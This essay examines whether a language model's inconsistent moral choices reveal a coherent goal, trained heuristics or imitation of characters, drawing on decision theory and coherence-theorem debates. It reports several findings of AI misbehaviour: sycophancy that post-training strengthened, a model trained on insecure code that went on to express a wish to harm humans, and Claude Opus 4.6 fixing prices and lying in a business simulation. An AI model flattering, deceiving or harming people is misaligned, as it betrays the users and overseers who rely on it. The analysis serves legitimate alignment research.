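# Using patterns of inconsistency to infer what kind of values a model has learned

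## Three explanations for a model's inconsistent choices

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by predicting large amounts of text. People ask them for advice on moral and personal matters, and researchers question them to find out what values they have learned. Their answers are often inconsistent. In an example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, a user is on an important call while a roommate has a serious problem. A model may answer no when asked whether the user should leave the call to help, and no again when asked whether the user should stay on the call rather than help. Rejecting one option amounts to recommending the other, so the model has recommended both.

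*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that its four models leaned towards "no" however the question was worded, as in the example. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) found related faults in newer models, some of which lean towards the affirmative verdict instead.

Such a pair of answers could have three explanations. The model may have a settled view about calls and roommates, but the wording of one question distorted its answer. It may have learned to answer "no" to questions of a certain kind, whatever they are about. Or it may be reproducing the way people, or some particular sort of person, would answer. Each explanation would produce a different pattern of inconsistencies over many questions, so that pattern might help us tell them apart.

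### Preferences, rankings and cycles

The terms "prefer" and "coherent" come from decision theory. Here, a model prefers one outcome to another if it picks the first over the second, which implies nothing about feelings. Its preferences are coherent if a single ranking can reproduce them. For example, a model choosing which project to fund might pick a clinic over a school, the school over a library, and the clinic over the library. These preferences are coherent because ranking the clinic first, the school second and the library third reproduces all three choices.

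A utility function assigns numbers to such a ranking, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Here the numbers could be 10, 5 and 1 or 10, 8 and 1, because only the order matters when there is no risk. With risk, the sizes matter too. For example, a model might have to choose between the school for certain and a coin toss between the clinic and the library. The toss has an expected utility of 5.5, the average of 10 and 1. A model with the first set of numbers should take the toss, because the school is worth only 5 to it, while a model with the second set should take the school, which is worth 8. A model's choices among risky options are coherent if it always takes the option with the highest expected utility under a single utility function.

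Now suppose the model picks the library over the clinic but keeps its other two choices the same. No utility function can reproduce this preference cycle, because the clinic's number would have to be higher than the school's, the school's higher than the library's, and the library's higher than the clinic's. The roommate answers contain the same contradiction with only two options, because they rank staying above leaving and leaving above staying.

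### Where values and habits could come from

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned to predict the next piece of text in books, articles, code and forum threads. That text records what people wanted and how they judged one another, including their biases, and a model has to learn all of this to predict the text well. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by giving it example conversations to copy and reinforcing the responses they or their raters like. This could instil a value, such as concern for the user, or equally a habit that happened to earn approval.

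Pretraining can leave a model with habits that post-training then strengthens or weakens. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with the user, in three models whose developers had released a saved copy from each stage of training. In one test, a user describes their background and beliefs and then asks which of two positions the model supports. The base models sided with the user 71 to 72 per cent of the time, and the finished assistants did so 92 to 94 per cent of the time. In another test, the user pushes back against a correct answer, and the finished assistants gave in less often than the base models.

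### Goal, heuristics or imitation

The most ambitious explanation is that a model's choices express one coherent goal or system of values. The current reference point for this view is *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The team drew pairs from a list of 500 outcomes and had 23 models pick one from each pair, with no neutral answer allowed (a forced choice). The outcomes ranged from the gift of a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. Larger models' choices came close to fitting a single utility function. The team concluded that value systems emerge as models grow, and that describing models as "parroting" opinions overlooks this.

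If they are right, one ranking should reproduce a model's choices under any fair wording and predict its choices among options that have not yet been tested. Exceptions should be rare and fall mostly between options of nearly equal value. The roommate answers are hard to explain on this view, because a model whose goal concerned what happens to the roommate would have to have misread one of the two questions.

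A coherent ranking is also not enough to show that a model has a goal. In *The Persona Selection Model*, written at Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe agency as roughly the combination of preferences about future states, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and behaviour that brings about the preferred states. Forced choices give direct evidence only about the preferences.

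A rival explanation is that the model has no single ranking. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed shard theory as an account of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives their example of a friend's smile. The smile activates a person's reward centre, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as the decision to visit the friend. This leaves a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in the right context. Post-training also works by reinforcement, so something similar could happen in a language model. The introduction to Pope's interview on the podcast AXRP (2023) includes the question of whether superhuman AI would be a coherent optimiser or "a mishmash of contextually activated desires".

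A shard may be quite complex, like concern for a friend. The simplest kind is a trained heuristic, a learned rule that links a feature of the situation to a response without weighing the outcome as a whole. If a bundle of heuristics drives a model's choices, those choices should depend on cues. Adding a cue should flip the answer even when the outcomes on offer stay the same, though the model may look perfectly consistent as long as the cues don't change. Heuristics easily explain the roommate case, since a rule such as "when a yes-or-no question asks for moral approval, answer no" produces both answers without referring to roommates.

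The remaining explanation starts from pretraining. In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus distinguished the trained predictor, a simulator, from the characters in the text it generates, which janus called simulacra. The simulator need not share any character's aims, and it can portray irrational people as readily as rational ones, because accurate prediction doesn't require the predicted person to be rational. Janus concluded that a utility function describes such a system poorly. The people in the training text rarely act optimally, they want incompatible things, and much of the text, such as the year in a timestamp, doesn't record anyone pursuing a goal.

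Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed a related account in 2023, in which a chatbot engages in role play. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) summarise this as the view that a chatbot is a superposition of billions of possible characters with no single stable identity. They contrast it directly with Mazeika and colleagues' account of emergent values.

Marks and colleagues connect the idea to how developers now build assistants. On their persona selection model, a base model can simulate many characters, or personas, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to. Their best evidence comes from experiments with insecure code. Researchers trained a model to put security holes into code without being asked, and it went on to express a wish to harm humans in conversations unrelated to code. When the training prompts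 openly requested insecure code, this broader hostility did not appear, even though the code was the same. A narrow rule about code would explain neither result. Both make sense if training changes the model's idea of who the Assistant is, because someone who sabotages code unasked is probably malicious, while someone who writes insecure code on request is just doing what the user asked.

If a model's inconsistencies come from imitation, they should have the same direction and roughly the same size as those of the people or characters it imitates, and they should change when the prompt elicits a different character. The roommate answers are evidence against the simplest form of this explanation, because people show little of this bias towards "no".

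Marks and colleagues have a reply to cases of this kind. They report that Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, worked out internally that it was true, answered "No", and then corrected itself. They trace the slip to a strong bias towards "No" on simple arithmetic questions, which sounds like a trained heuristic. But their best guess is that the model was trying to portray one character from conflicting instructions, which were that the Assistant is knowledgeable and that it says no to what look like trick questions. This may well be right, but it makes the imitation explanation hard to test, because almost any inhuman mistake can be explained as a poor portrayal of a good character. The explanation is testable only if its defenders state in advance which character the model is playing and which mistakes that character would make.

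### Random noise

Before using this reasoning, a researcher has to rule out random sampling as the cause of the inconsistency. A language model usually draws each word at random from a set of likely ones, so it can answer the same question differently each time, and chance alone will produce cycles in its choices.

Suppose a model ranks clinic above school above library, but on each comparison it picks the lower-ranked option with probability *e*, independently of the others. A cycle can arise in two ways. The model may get only clinic against library wrong, with probability *e*(1 − *e*)², or it may get only that comparison right, with probability *e*²(1 − *e*). The sum is *e*(1 − *e*). A model that errs one time in ten will therefore produce a cycle in 9 per cent of such triples even though its underlying preferences are coherent, and a model that answers by coin toss will do so in 25 per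 cent.

If a researcher asks each question many times and takes the majority answer, cycles caused by random slips fade and systematic ones remain. The direction of the inconsistencies also helps identify noise, because noise does not favour one direction. Huang put the same moral dilemmas to models in matched pairs of wordings and found that the answers split most widely where the model was close to undecided, which is also where noise would have the most effect. In the case Huang plotted dilemma by dilemma, however, the splits all went the same way.

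Some systematic effects are very weak evidence about a model's values. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to moral questions shifted when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". Repeating the question would not remove this effect, so researchers also have to vary the labels and the order of the options.

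### Why the explanations are hard to separate

More than one of the three explanations can apply to the same model. Huang's experiment covered 20 dilemmas, ten models and about 1.35 million trials. The models answered yes-or-no questions, rated each course of action on numerical scales, and separately stated a decision in their own words. The ratings stayed fairly stable across different scales and phrasings, and they agreed well with the free-text decisions (a median correlation of 0.87). The same models' yes-or-no answers changed a great deal with the answer word, the printed order or a tendency to favor affirmative verdicts. The models seem to evaluate each dilemma fairly consistently, but response habits distort their yes-or-no answers. An evaluator would therefore find heuristics in the yes-or-no answers alone, but something much closer to a value system in the ratings alone.

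Heuristics and imitation can also combine. Marks and colleagues describe a possible "router", a simple mechanism from post-training that selects which persona answers. Each persona might have coherent preferences, but the system's choices as a whole might still not fit any single ranking.

Imitation can be coherent. A model that consistently portrayed one character with firm, well-ordered preferences would pass every test of coherence that a model with a goal would pass. This weakens Mazeika and colleagues' inference from coherence to values. Their results are evidence against a model that imitates a different person in every answer, but a model that has settled on a single role could produce the same results.

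Marks and colleagues report an experiment that comes close to observing a model's preferences when it isn't playing the Assistant. They wrote a user's message in which a coin toss decides between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes, working out a dice probability, and one it strongly dislikes, planning the poisoning of a city's water supply. They stopped the message just before the result and let the model finish the user's sentence. It wrote the outcome leading to the preferred task 88 per cent of the time and the other outcome 1 per cent of the time. Across many variants of the experiment, the base model typically gave the two outcomes roughly equal odds, so the preference came from post-training, and it affected text that was not in the Assistant's voice. The underlying model may have acquired the preference itself, or the Assistant's traits may carry over into whatever the model writes.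 Marks and colleagues think the result is compatible with either explanation.

Which explanation is right matters most in situations that nobody has tested, because each predicts different behaviour there. Ajayi and colleagues argue that nobody can rely on an agent whose choice in one situation gives no clue to its choice in a related one. In a simulation that Marks and colleagues mention, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to run a business for maximum profit, and it fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations. If the model was pursuing a coherent goal of profit, it should stop lying wherever honesty is more profitable and find new tricks wherever the old ones fail. If the words "maximise profits" triggered a heuristic, the behaviour should stop when the instruction is phrased differently. If the model was playing a ruthless trader, it should also do other things such a person would do,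 which might include cheating the owner of the business.

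## How consistent a goal-directed system should be

The usual argument for expecting a goal-directed system to be consistent is that inconsistency wastes resources. For example, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A can repeatedly pay to trade one for another and end up with the one it started with. This argument is strong against circular preferences but much weaker against some other inconsistencies, so it matters which kind a researcher has found.

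### The money pump

Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a job candidate in 1955 with an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. The dean could instead offer an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate chooses the higher rank when it costs only $500, but chooses the higher salary when the difference is $1,000. They therefore prefer full to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full.

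The dean charges a $20 bribe for each swap. The candidate exchanges the full professorship for the assistant one, then the assistant one for the associate one, and then the associate one for the full professorship. They now hold their original offer and are $60 poorer. The dean can start again, and ten rounds would cost the candidate $600. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

Foresight can stop this version. A candidate who knows there will be exactly three offers can work backwards from the last. They would accept the third offer, so accepting the second means ending up with the full professorship and a $60 loss. They would rather be an assistant professor, so they pay $20 once, refuse the second offer, and keep a job they prefer to the one they started with.

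Gustafsson therefore builds a pump that works on people with foresight. In a version with the same three jobs, the dean announces the whole schedule in advance:

1. The candidate may pay $20 to keep the full professorship, which ends the matter.
2. If they refuse, they may take the associate professorship for free, which also ends the matter.
3. If they refuse again, they may take the assistant professorship for free or keep the full professorship for free.

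At the third step the candidate would take the assistant professorship. They would foresee this at the second step and take the associate professorship, which they prefer. The first step is then a choice between the full professorship minus $20 and the associate professorship, so they pay the $20. If they had refused every offer, they would have had the same job and kept the money. The argument's only assumption about the size of the fee is that the candidate would pay at least a little to get the job they prefer.

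The candidate could still escape by deciding at the outset to refuse every offer and sticking to that decision. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* makes a similar objection, that the arguments ignore an agent's ability to look at the whole sequence and remember its plan. Gustafsson replies that at the third step the candidate still prefers the assistant professorship, so sticking to the plan would mean choosing against their own preference, and that having made a plan is no reason to do that. But this reply is about what is rational, and an AI system that stuck to its plans would keep its $20 whether or not doing so was rational.

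### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem proves

For risky choices, the standard account of coherence comes from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences over lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. The theorem has four axioms, which the earlier example of a model funding a clinic, a school or a library can illustrate:

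- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes the clinic at least as much as the school, and the school at least as much as the library, it likes the clinic at least as much as the library.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers the clinic to the school, it also prefers a 50 per cent chance of the clinic to a 50 per cent chance of the school when the library is the alternative in both cases.
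- **Continuity.** If the agent ranks the school between the other two, a gamble between the clinic and the library beats the school when the clinic is likely enough, and loses to it when the clinic is unlikely enough.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value is always higher for the lottery the agent prefers. The axioms also provide a way to find each option's utility. If the clinic is set at 10 and the library at 1, the school's utility depends on the probability *p* at which the agent is indifferent between the school for certain and a gamble that gives the clinic with probability *p* and the library otherwise. The school's utility is 10*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 9*p*. An agent that is indifferent when *p* is 4/9 gives the school a utility of 5, and one that is indifferent when *p* is 7/9 gives it 8.

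The theorem shows that preferences of a certain form can be described by a utility function, but not that any real agent has such preferences or that an agent without them will lose anything.

### The dispute over coherence theorems

Writers on AI safety have often drawn the stronger conclusion that sufficiently advanced AI will maximise expected utility. Elliott Thornley reconstructs their argument in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Its first premise is that certain theorems prove that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless its choices can be represented as maximising expected utility. A dominated strategy leaves the agent worse off than some alternative in a respect it cares about, and better off in none. The second premise is that sufficiently advanced AI will not pursue such strategies.

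Thornley examined the theorems these writers cite and found that none supports the first claim. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and others like it are not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do involve sets of bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem comes closest, because it links avoiding dominated policies to maximising expected utility. But it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

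One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the essay said the title was wrong and wanted a more compelling case against completeness. Whether to call these results "coherence theorems" is mostly a matter of terminology, but the commenter is right that a lot depends on completeness. Thornley points out that Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume it.

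Gustafsson gives a money-pump argument against cyclic preferences. Thornley's defence of incomplete preferences also rules out cycles, because it assumes that strict preferences are transitive. A cycle of strict preferences is therefore a problem on either account, and the remaining dispute is about agents that have no preference between some of their options.

### Gaps in preference

An agent can lack a preference between two things for different reasons. It may be indifferent, as most people would be between two pots of ten dollar bills. One more dollar in either pot would settle the choice. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album might be unable to decide, even if the egg came with an extra dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. Gaps violate completeness, so no single utility function can represent the preferences of an agent that has them.

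Preference gaps also seem to expose an agent to a money pump. An agent that holds the egg and a dollar might swap them for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it has lost a dollar. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. The agent would then keep the album and refuse the egg alone, because it has already given up the egg and the dollar. If it can foresee the trades, this policy never requires it to choose against a preference.

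Gustafsson has a more elaborate pump for gaps. Suppose the agent owns the egg and knows that it will receive these offers in order, with acceptance of any of the first three ending the matter:

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Exchange the egg for the album.
4. Either keep the egg for free, or exchange it for the album and pay $1.

At the fourth offer the agent has a gap and might choose either option. If it refuses the album at the third offer, it risks paying $1 for the album later, with no chance of getting anything it likes better than the album. A cautious agent therefore takes the album at the third offer. This means that at the second offer it is choosing between the egg minus $2 and the album, which is another gap, so it might choose either. Refusing the first offer then risks paying $2 for the egg instead of $1, with no chance of anything better, so the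 agent accepts and pays $1 for an egg it could have kept for free.

Thornley's policy would prevent this. An agent that had refused the album would not later accept the album with a dollar fee, so it could safely refuse every offer and keep the egg. Gustafsson considers a similar rule and asks why the earlier refusal should matter, since by the fourth offer the album without a fee is no longer available. This is a serious question about rationality, but it is a weaker objection to a prediction about AI, because training could plausibly produce a rule that avoids losses and never requires the agent to act against its preferences.

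Sami Petersen formalizes the idea in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Petersen's agent considers the plans it now finds acceptable and picks any that was not strictly worse than another of them at an earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent that follows this rule and works backwards never knowingly accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. The proofs allow gaps in preference but exclude any cycle that contains a strict preference.

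A remaining worry is that such an agent will gradually start acting as if it had no gaps in its preferences. Petersen describes a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. It picks one arbitrarily, and once it starts walking, an observer can predict where it will end up. Petersen thinks this is harmless because the mule could equally have picked the other. Petersen also proves limits on how many gaps can close for agents that discover new options as they go. A commenter on Petersen's post replies that after its first pick the agent behaves as though its preferences were complete, and that this is what matters to anyone who wants to control it.

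The commenter's point also matters for inference. A gap might not appear in the record of one long task, because the agent settles on a plan early and follows it. Researchers would see the gap only if they started the same task many times and the agent chose different plans.

### Whether pressure toward coherence acts in practice

Gustafsson's argument concerns what rationality requires, so it does not assume that anyone is likely to meet a money pump. To predict that an AI system will be coherent, one needs a process that would make it so. Grace (2021) suggests three in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*: the agent may correct itself, its designers or a selection process may favour coherent versions of it, or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones.

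The essay *Agency and Coherence* illustrates selection with a population of replicators that have random reflexes. Some of them turn one situation into a second, the second into a third, and the third back into the first. When these changes use energy or time, a replicator that repeats the cycle wastes resources that a rival could spend on reproducing.

Grace's example of self-correction is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and can't attend the morning classes that justified the upgrade. Grace was responding to Rohin Shah, who had pointed out that any behaviour fits some utility function, a view Richard Ngo shared. The program might, for instance, like agreeing to offers. Grace answers that the program's actual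 motives matter. If it wants its user to have a good membership and to save money, but weighs these inconsistently from one offer to the next, it has a reason to change.

The program can act on that reason only if it or its maker notices the inconsistency, cares about it and can fix it. Grace does not know how strong the pressure to become coherent is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still reliably violate the expected-utility axioms in a test called the Allais paradox.

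Grace also expects a corrected agent to resemble its former self. An agent that is indifferent about trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red ball will probably settle on a rate of about twelve, and is unlikely to develop a new desire. Researchers can therefore check whether a model that revises an inconsistent choice brings it into line with most of its other choices, as it should if it has a goal.

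Consistency also takes effort. The 500 outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used can form more than 20 million groups of three, and each group could contain a cycle. Checking them all would be wasteful for a system that will face only a few of these choices. Someone who wanted to exploit a cycle would also have to find it and have the right things to trade, and lying to the system might well be easier.

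### Which inconsistencies count against a goal

A goal-directed system could therefore keep many inconsistencies, particularly ones that do little harm or that nobody is likely to exploit. For example, an AI agent that buys computing time for a company might have cyclic preferences among three suppliers, with each switch costing $20. If it can switch only once a year, the cycle wastes $20 a year and may not be worth finding and fixing. If it switches every night, it wastes $7,300 a year. If it has also noted the fees in the accounts and kept switching, it is hard to believe that it is trying to keep costs down.

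Before drawing that conclusion, a researcher should check that the agent could have foreseen and avoided the loss. As Thornley notes, an agent that does not know which trades are coming, or cannot reason ahead, may lose money without any defect in its preferences. The agent must also care about what it loses. The nightly switching is evidence against a goal of saving money, but not against a goal of spreading work among suppliers. The researcher therefore needs evidence from the agent's other choices that it saves money when it plainly can.

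Gaps create a further difficulty because they can look like cycles when the agent is forced to choose. The agent that cannot compare the egg with the album may pick the album over the egg with a dollar, and the egg alone over the album. It will certainly pick the egg with a dollar over the egg alone. These three choices form a cycle, although the agent's only firm preference is for the egg with a dollar over the egg alone.

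Adding a small bonus to one option can help distinguish a gap in an agent's preferences from a genuine cycle. If there is a gap, adding a dollar to either option often doesn't settle the choice, and the agent's answers may vary between runs. In a genuine cycle, the agent chooses firmly between each pair of options and will pay a little to get the one it prefers.

In most chatbot conversations, a model loses nothing when its preferences form a cycle. Unless the product adds some form of memory, each conversation starts without any record of the others. A model might recommend the clinic over the school to one user, the school over the library to another, and the library over the clinic to a third. Those three answers never appear together in its context. It also can't follow Thornley's policy from one conversation to the next, because it has no record of the options it turned down.

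Training may leave such cycles in place for the same reason. If developers reward responses one conversation at a time, a model loses no reward when its answers in different conversations conflict, so it could keep its cycles through a lot of this training even if it also acquired definite goals. Developers could reward consistency across conversations directly, and long tasks with a budget and a running record could penalise cycles without anyone intending it. A cycle is therefore much stronger evidence against a goal when a model repeats it to its own detriment in a long task than when it appears in a questionnaire.

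Coherence in a questionnaire needs some explanation other than the threat of loss. The models that Mazeika and colleagues tested had nothing to lose by any answer, yet the larger ones were nearly coherent.

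## Why choices alone cannot settle what a model values

Knowing exactly how a model would answer every possible question would still not show what it values, because choices depend both on what an agent wants and on how well it acts on what it wants. A chess player who loses on purpose can make the same moves as one who plays badly while trying to win.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general version of this point in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They were considering AI systems that try to learn what people want by watching them, but their argument applies equally to people who try to learn what an AI system values by watching it.

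### Rewards and planners

Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into two parts. Its reward function, *R*, gives a number to each action in each situation, with higher numbers for actions the agent values more. Its planner, *p*, which includes all the agent's skill, bias and confusion, turns the reward function into a policy, π, that specifies what the agent does in each situation. An observer sees only the policy and has to work out which planner and reward function produced it, and any pair for which *p*(*R*) = π is a candidate.

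Take a model that faces only two situations, a polite request and a rude one. It helps the polite user and refuses the rude one. Most people would probably say that it values helping but that rudeness throws it off. At least four other explanations fit its behaviour just as well:

| Explanation | Polite user: reward for helping, refusing | Rude user: reward for helping, refusing | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
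| It values helping, but rudeness throws it off | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Picks the higher reward if the user is polite, the lower if rude |
| It values refusing, but politeness throws it off | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Picks the lower reward if the user is polite, the higher if rude |
| It values nothing | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Indifferent: helps polite users and refuses rude ones whatever the rewards |
| It wants exactly what it does | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Greedy: always picks the higher reward |
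| It wants the opposite of everything it does | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Anti-greedy: always picks the lower reward |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy explanations degenerate. Anyone can construct them for any agent from its behavior alone.

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. To prove it, they use a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

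More observation would not help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the agent's whole policy. Other ambiguities about rewards are less serious. Doubling every reward does not change which action is best, and an observer who is unsure how a perfectly rational agent ranks two things can watch it in more environments. If the agent may be irrational in unknown ways, however, the ambiguity does affect which action is best, and watching the agent in more environments does not resolve it. An AI system trying to serve such an agent could also do a lot of damage. Whatever the system did, some reward function consistent with the evidence would make its shortfall at least half as large as the worst shortfall possible.

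### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out the silly ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that can write it out, a standard way to make Occam's razor precise. The silly explanations are very simple by this measure.

A very short program can recover a policy from any explanation that fits it, by applying the planner to the reward function, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy itself. The degenerate explanations are hardly any longer than the policy. The indifferent one is the policy plus an instruction to ignore all rewards. The greedy one assigns a reward of 1 to each action in the policy and adds an instruction to pick the action with the largest reward.

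Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't even distinguish a set of values from its opposite. Reversing both the rewards and the planner's response to them leaves the choices unchanged and adds only two minus signs to the description. So "it values helping, but rudeness makes it err" is about as simple as "it values refusing, but politeness makes it err".

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a realistic account of a person would be more complex than the degenerate ones, because it would have to specify how strongly each bias acts in each situation. In an experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic account has to separate how much people like chocolate from how easily an irrelevant number sways them, and their purchases alone don't show how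 much each contributes to the price they pay. This argument is informal, and they call its conclusion a conjecture. The formal results depend on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the realistic account is one character long. They hold for languages in which operations such as "pick the largest number" are short, which seems a fair requirement.

It is easy to dismiss the explanation that a person values nothing, because we already know that people want things. For a language model, that explanation is plausible, because a bundle of trained heuristics is very close to a planner that gives fixed responses whatever the rewards are. The simplicity of this explanation is not evidence that the model lacks a goal, since the explanation would be just as simple if the model had one.

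Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what the agent is likely to value and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The observer cannot get these from behaviour. People make such assumptions constantly. If a woman drops her phone down a drain, everyone nearby will probably agree that she didn't mean to. Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement as evidence that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone.

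A poor assumption about how an agent chooses can be worse than no assumption. Many methods for inferring rewards assume that an agent usually picks the better option and that its mistakes are random. If the mistakes are systematic, using such a method means treating them as desires. For example, if a model answers "no" to most moral questions, the result would be that it disapproves of almost everything.

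### How to make any behaviour look coherent

Rohin Shah observes that any behaviour maximises some utility function, and his argument works much like the greedy explanation. It defines utility over histories, meaning everything that has happened to a system up to a given moment. After each history, the function assigns 1 to whatever the system does next and 0 to everything else it could have done. Grace gives the example of a creature that just twitches, which maximises a utility function that favours exactly those twitches. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* concludes that no record of behaviour can show an agent to be incoherent, because the agent might rate that history above all others.

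Redescribing the outcomes can also remove any contradiction between particular choices. Suppose a model would save a life rather than a painting if the user asks politely, but the painting rather than the life if the user asks bluntly. No ranking of "saving the life" and "saving the painting" can reproduce both choices. But if the tone of the request counts as part of each outcome, there are four outcomes to rank, and a consistent ranking can put saving the life above saving the painting when the user is polite and below it when the user is blunt.

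This works for longer cycles too, such as the earlier one among the clinic, the school and the library. If we count "a clinic instead of a school" and "a clinic instead of a library" as different outcomes, and split the other two projects the same way, the three choices involve six outcomes, each appearing in only one choice. Assigning a utility of 1 to each outcome the model picked and 0 to each one it turned down reproduces all three choices.

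Some redescriptions are reasonable. A dinner guest may take an apple from a full bowl but leave the last one, because taking the last apple is rude. A researcher could forbid redescription by counting only the final state of the world, but then the polite guest would look irrational, and so would anyone who cares about keeping promises.

A better test is whether the redescription predicts other behaviour. A guest who cares about manners should also leave the last biscuit. If a model really values saving lives for polite people, it should favour polite users in other ways, perhaps by answering them first when two requests arrive together. The utility function that gives a 1 to whatever the model picked makes no such predictions. If the next question is about a clinic and a museum, the function can't assign a number to either choice until the model has answered.

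### Comparing explanations fixed in advance

Researchers can make progress by comparing a few explanations and committing beforehand to what each one predicts. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) develops a formal method of this kind. It describes a system either as a device, which maps inputs directly to outputs, or as an agent, which optimises some function. It then uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, to calculate from behaviour alone the probability that the system is an agent. The paper illustrates the method with an object moving around a small grid. The method doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because its answer depends on which devices and agents the researcher considers and how likely each seemed at the start.

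The same method applies to goals, heuristics and imitation. Suppose a researcher plans to reword a moral question without changing the facts, and considers the three explanations equally likely. Before running the test, the researcher writes down how probable it is that the model's answer will flip:

- 0.05 if the model has a goal, because it would have to misread one of the questions;
- 0.6 if it relies on heuristics, because the new wording probably adds or removes a cue;
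- 0.1 if it imitates people, because people seldom change their answer over this sort of rewording.

These numbers are only illustrative. If the answer flips, under Bayes' rule we multiply each explanation's starting probability of one third by its figure in the list, then divide by the sum of the three products, which is 0.25. The probability of heuristics rises to 0.2/0.25, or 80 per cent, while imitation falls to about 13 per cent and a goal to about 7 per cent.

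A defender of the goal explanation might respond that the model does have a goal, but one that concerns the wording of requests as well as their outcomes. This version fits the flip perfectly, so the defender gives the flip a probability of 1 under the goal explanation. Without any new evidence about the model, the probability of the goal explanation then rises from 7 to 59 per cent, while heuristics fall to 35 per cent and imitation to 6 per cent.

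The defender's argument fails because the same flexible goal would have fitted an unchanged answer equally well. The probabilities of the two results must sum to 1, so an explanation that doesn't favour either result should give each a probability of 0.5. With that figure, the probabilities are 42 per cent for a goal, 50 per cent for heuristics and 8 per cent for imitation.

Even this generous treatment stops working when there are more questions. Suppose the researcher tests eight, four of which contain a particular cue. The heuristic explanation, fixed in advance, assigns a 0.6 chance of a flip to each question with the cue and a 0.05 chance to each of the others. The model then flips on exactly the four questions with the cue. This pattern has a probability of 0.6⁴ × 0.95⁴, or about 0.106, under the heuristic explanation. It has a probability of 0.5⁸, or about 0.004, under the elastic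 goal, which assigns every question a 0.5 chance of a flip. The pattern is therefore about 27 times as probable under the heuristic explanation.

Heuristic explanations can also be adjusted to fit the data. A researcher who looks for the cue only after seeing the flips has many candidates to choose from, such as the length of the question, a particular verb or the order of the options. A feature that is present or absent at random in each of eight questions has a 1 in 256 chance of matching the flips exactly. Someone who tries a hundred such features has about a 32 per cent chance of finding at least one match by luck, so the cue also needs to predict flips on new questions.

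The figures are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. The 0.05 assumes that a model with a goal would rarely misread a question. If it misread questions often enough to make the figure 0.3, a single flip would leave the probability of a goal at 30 per cent rather than 7. Researchers can check this assumption, for instance by asking the model factual questions about the same passages to see how often it misunderstands them. The comparison still needs assumptions, but other people can see them and test some of them.

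A test can help separate two explanations if it changes something that would affect the model's answer under one but not the other. For example, the researcher could raise the number of lives at stake. A model that is trying to save lives should eventually switch to the option that saves more of them, whereas a model that responds to the word "kill" may not. The researcher would learn little by repeating the same reworded question, because a heuristic and a stable misreading would both produce the same answer again.

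Asking the model to answer as a different character helps separate heuristics from imitation. Suppose the flip has a 0.9 chance of persisting in the new character if heuristics cause it, and a 0.3 chance if imitation does. If it persists, the odds in favour of heuristics over imitation rise from 6:1 to 18:1. Comparing versions of the model from before and after a training stage can separate the explanations further.

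### Are values anything more than the best explanation?

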